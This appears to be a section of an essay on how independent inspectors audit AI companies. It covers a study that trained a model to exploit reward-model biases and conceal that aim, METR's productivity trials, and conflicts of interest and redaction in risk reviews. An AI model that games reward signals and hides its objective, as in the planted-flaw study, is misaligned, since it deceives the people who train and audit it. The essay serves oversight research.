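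### Audits with a planted answer

Nobody knew the correct answer in these cases, so there was no way to tell whether the inspectors were right. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes testing inspectors by building a model with a known flaw and seeing who finds it.

Reward models are the AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. One team of researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned to pursue high scores in general. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

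Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After a period of open-ended work, they learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. In the best team, one researcher found the documents that revealed the answer in 90 minutes.

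Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, partly because a real flaw may not have a handful of documents that explain it. The sample is also very small. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 19% to 99%. If auditors who never raise false alarms find a flaw 19% of the time, a clean report from them is only 1.2 times as likely when the model has no flaw as when it has one. If they find it 99% of the time, a clean report is 100 times as likely. A company that publishes a clean audit should therefore also publish how often the same auditors find planted flaws.

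METR's October reviewers had less to work with than the team that failed, because they could not put questions to the model. Their judgement may still be right, but they had good reason to lack confidence in it.

Planted flaws could also show which side of the AI dispute is more biased. An organiser could give company staff and critics the same twenty models, ten of which have a hidden flaw. Suppose the staff miss four of the flawed models and wrongly flag one clean model, while the critics miss one and wrongly flag four. Each group is right about fifteen of the twenty, but the staff lean towards reassurance and the critics towards alarm. If the organiser had told everybody at the start that half the models were flawed, neither group could blame the result on the other's priors.

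### A trial in which everyone guessed wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested the common assumption at the time that AI tools made programmers faster. The study covered 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers reported how long they spent, and usually recorded their screens.

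| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | −43 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | −39 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | −57 |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | −58 |
| Measured effect | +19% | |

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). All the estimates were of a speedup, even though the experts knew the design of the trial and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier AI companies, but an interest in selling AI can't explain why academic economists made the same mistake.

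The outside experts may not have been biased. Earlier experiments with more artificial tasks had found that AI saved time, so the experts may have reasoned well from evidence that didn't apply to this case. The developers' second estimate is harder to excuse. They had just done some tasks with AI and others without it, yet their average estimate changed by only four points.

They were still closer to the truth than the experts, so familiarity with the work may have reduced their error without removing it. The trial is also a reason to distrust company surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them. METR cited its earlier research on such estimates when it criticised Anthropic's survey.

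The slowdown METR (2025) found is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools have improved so much. Even at the time, METR considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the more robust lesson, and thought about leading with it when announcing the results.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Developers returning from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR (2026) estimated that newly recruited developers needed only 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

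Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, don't trust these figures. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the researchers had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could say exactly how long a single task had taken. Suppose 40 of 80 developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other 40 save nothing, an average saving of 20%. If 30 of those who benefit refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 50 is only 8%. Even with perfect randomisation, the experiment would then badly underestimate how much time AI saves developers in general.

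A newer design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. But company staff, alarmed critics and sceptics could all predict the results of such experiments, and their predictions could be scored without relying on anyone's impression of the models.

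### The inspectors' own biases

METR appears in most of this evidence, so its leanings matter. It has said that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some company staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, is one of the three October reviewers. She used to research alignment at OpenAI, as Willison (2025) mentions in a blog post about the coding trial.

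SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission and answers the title's question "No." Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standard for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The post responded to Amodei's promise in September to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

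A sceptic might suspect the opposite bias, because recruitment and funding could favour alarm at METR as they do at other safety non-profits. So METR might be too gentle with a particular company because of its friendships, and also too worried about AI because of its purpose.

METR's conclusions don't settle which pull is stronger. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk was not significant, but thought some of the inferences might be overconfident. It also accepted Anthropic's overall verdict in May, October and November 2026, the last time in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). An inspector who was too friendly would have agreed all four times, but so would an accurate one if the risk really was low. The criticisms are better evidence of whether METR is too friendly,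 because they might lose METR goodwill at a company whose cooperation it needs. In the November review, for instance, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The company also has some control over what the public reads. It could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It wrote the first draft of the summary, let Anthropic edit it and approved the final text. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, but Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

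Even a veto that companies seldom use can distort the public record. Suppose inspectors write ten reviews, four of them damning, and companies block two of those four. The public then sees eight reviews, of which 25% are damning instead of 40%, though all eight may be honest.

Analysts' choices leave room for bias too. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled came from a small team that spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. An inspector who wanted to reassure or frighten people could have picked a number from that range to do so without falsifying anything.

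### Better terms for inspectors

Publication rights are the most obvious remedy, and METR's have improved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, to say that redactions had occurred, and to say whether its findings depended on them. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know how much of the argument is missing. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

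A stronger agreement would let the company remove trade secrets and security details from a review within a fixed time, but not block the review or edit its conclusions. The inspectors would also need access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, which probably requires a law.

A company can also appoint several reviewers with opposed views. It might give access to an alarmed critic, a sceptic and an auditor from another industry with no personal ties to anyone in AI, and have each write a report before reading the others'. If the critic and the sceptic both conclude that the monitoring is weak, their opposite leanings can't easily explain it. If they disagree, the company's researchers and everyone else can see which piece of evidence they interpreted differently. The drawback is that more people learn the company's secrets, and the company may have good reason not to trust some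 of them.

Before they get access, reviewers should also write down their current estimate of the risk, how they plan to analyse the data and what results would change their minds. That would make it much harder to choose between 1.1 and 2.9 after seeing which one suits them. The company should record its own conclusions at the same time, so that it can't quietly adjust them once the reviewers start asking questions.

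A recorded starting estimate would also help readers when the evidence must stay secret. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a model has hidden aims at 20% before she sees the company's confidential tests and at 8% afterwards. Her odds have fallen from 1:4 to about 1:11.5, so she has given the tests a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. A critic who started at 50% and trusts her reading of the tests can apply the same ratio and move to about 26%, while an insider who started at 2% would move to about 0.7%. If she had published only the 8%, the critic could have dismissed it as the opinion of someone who was never very worried.
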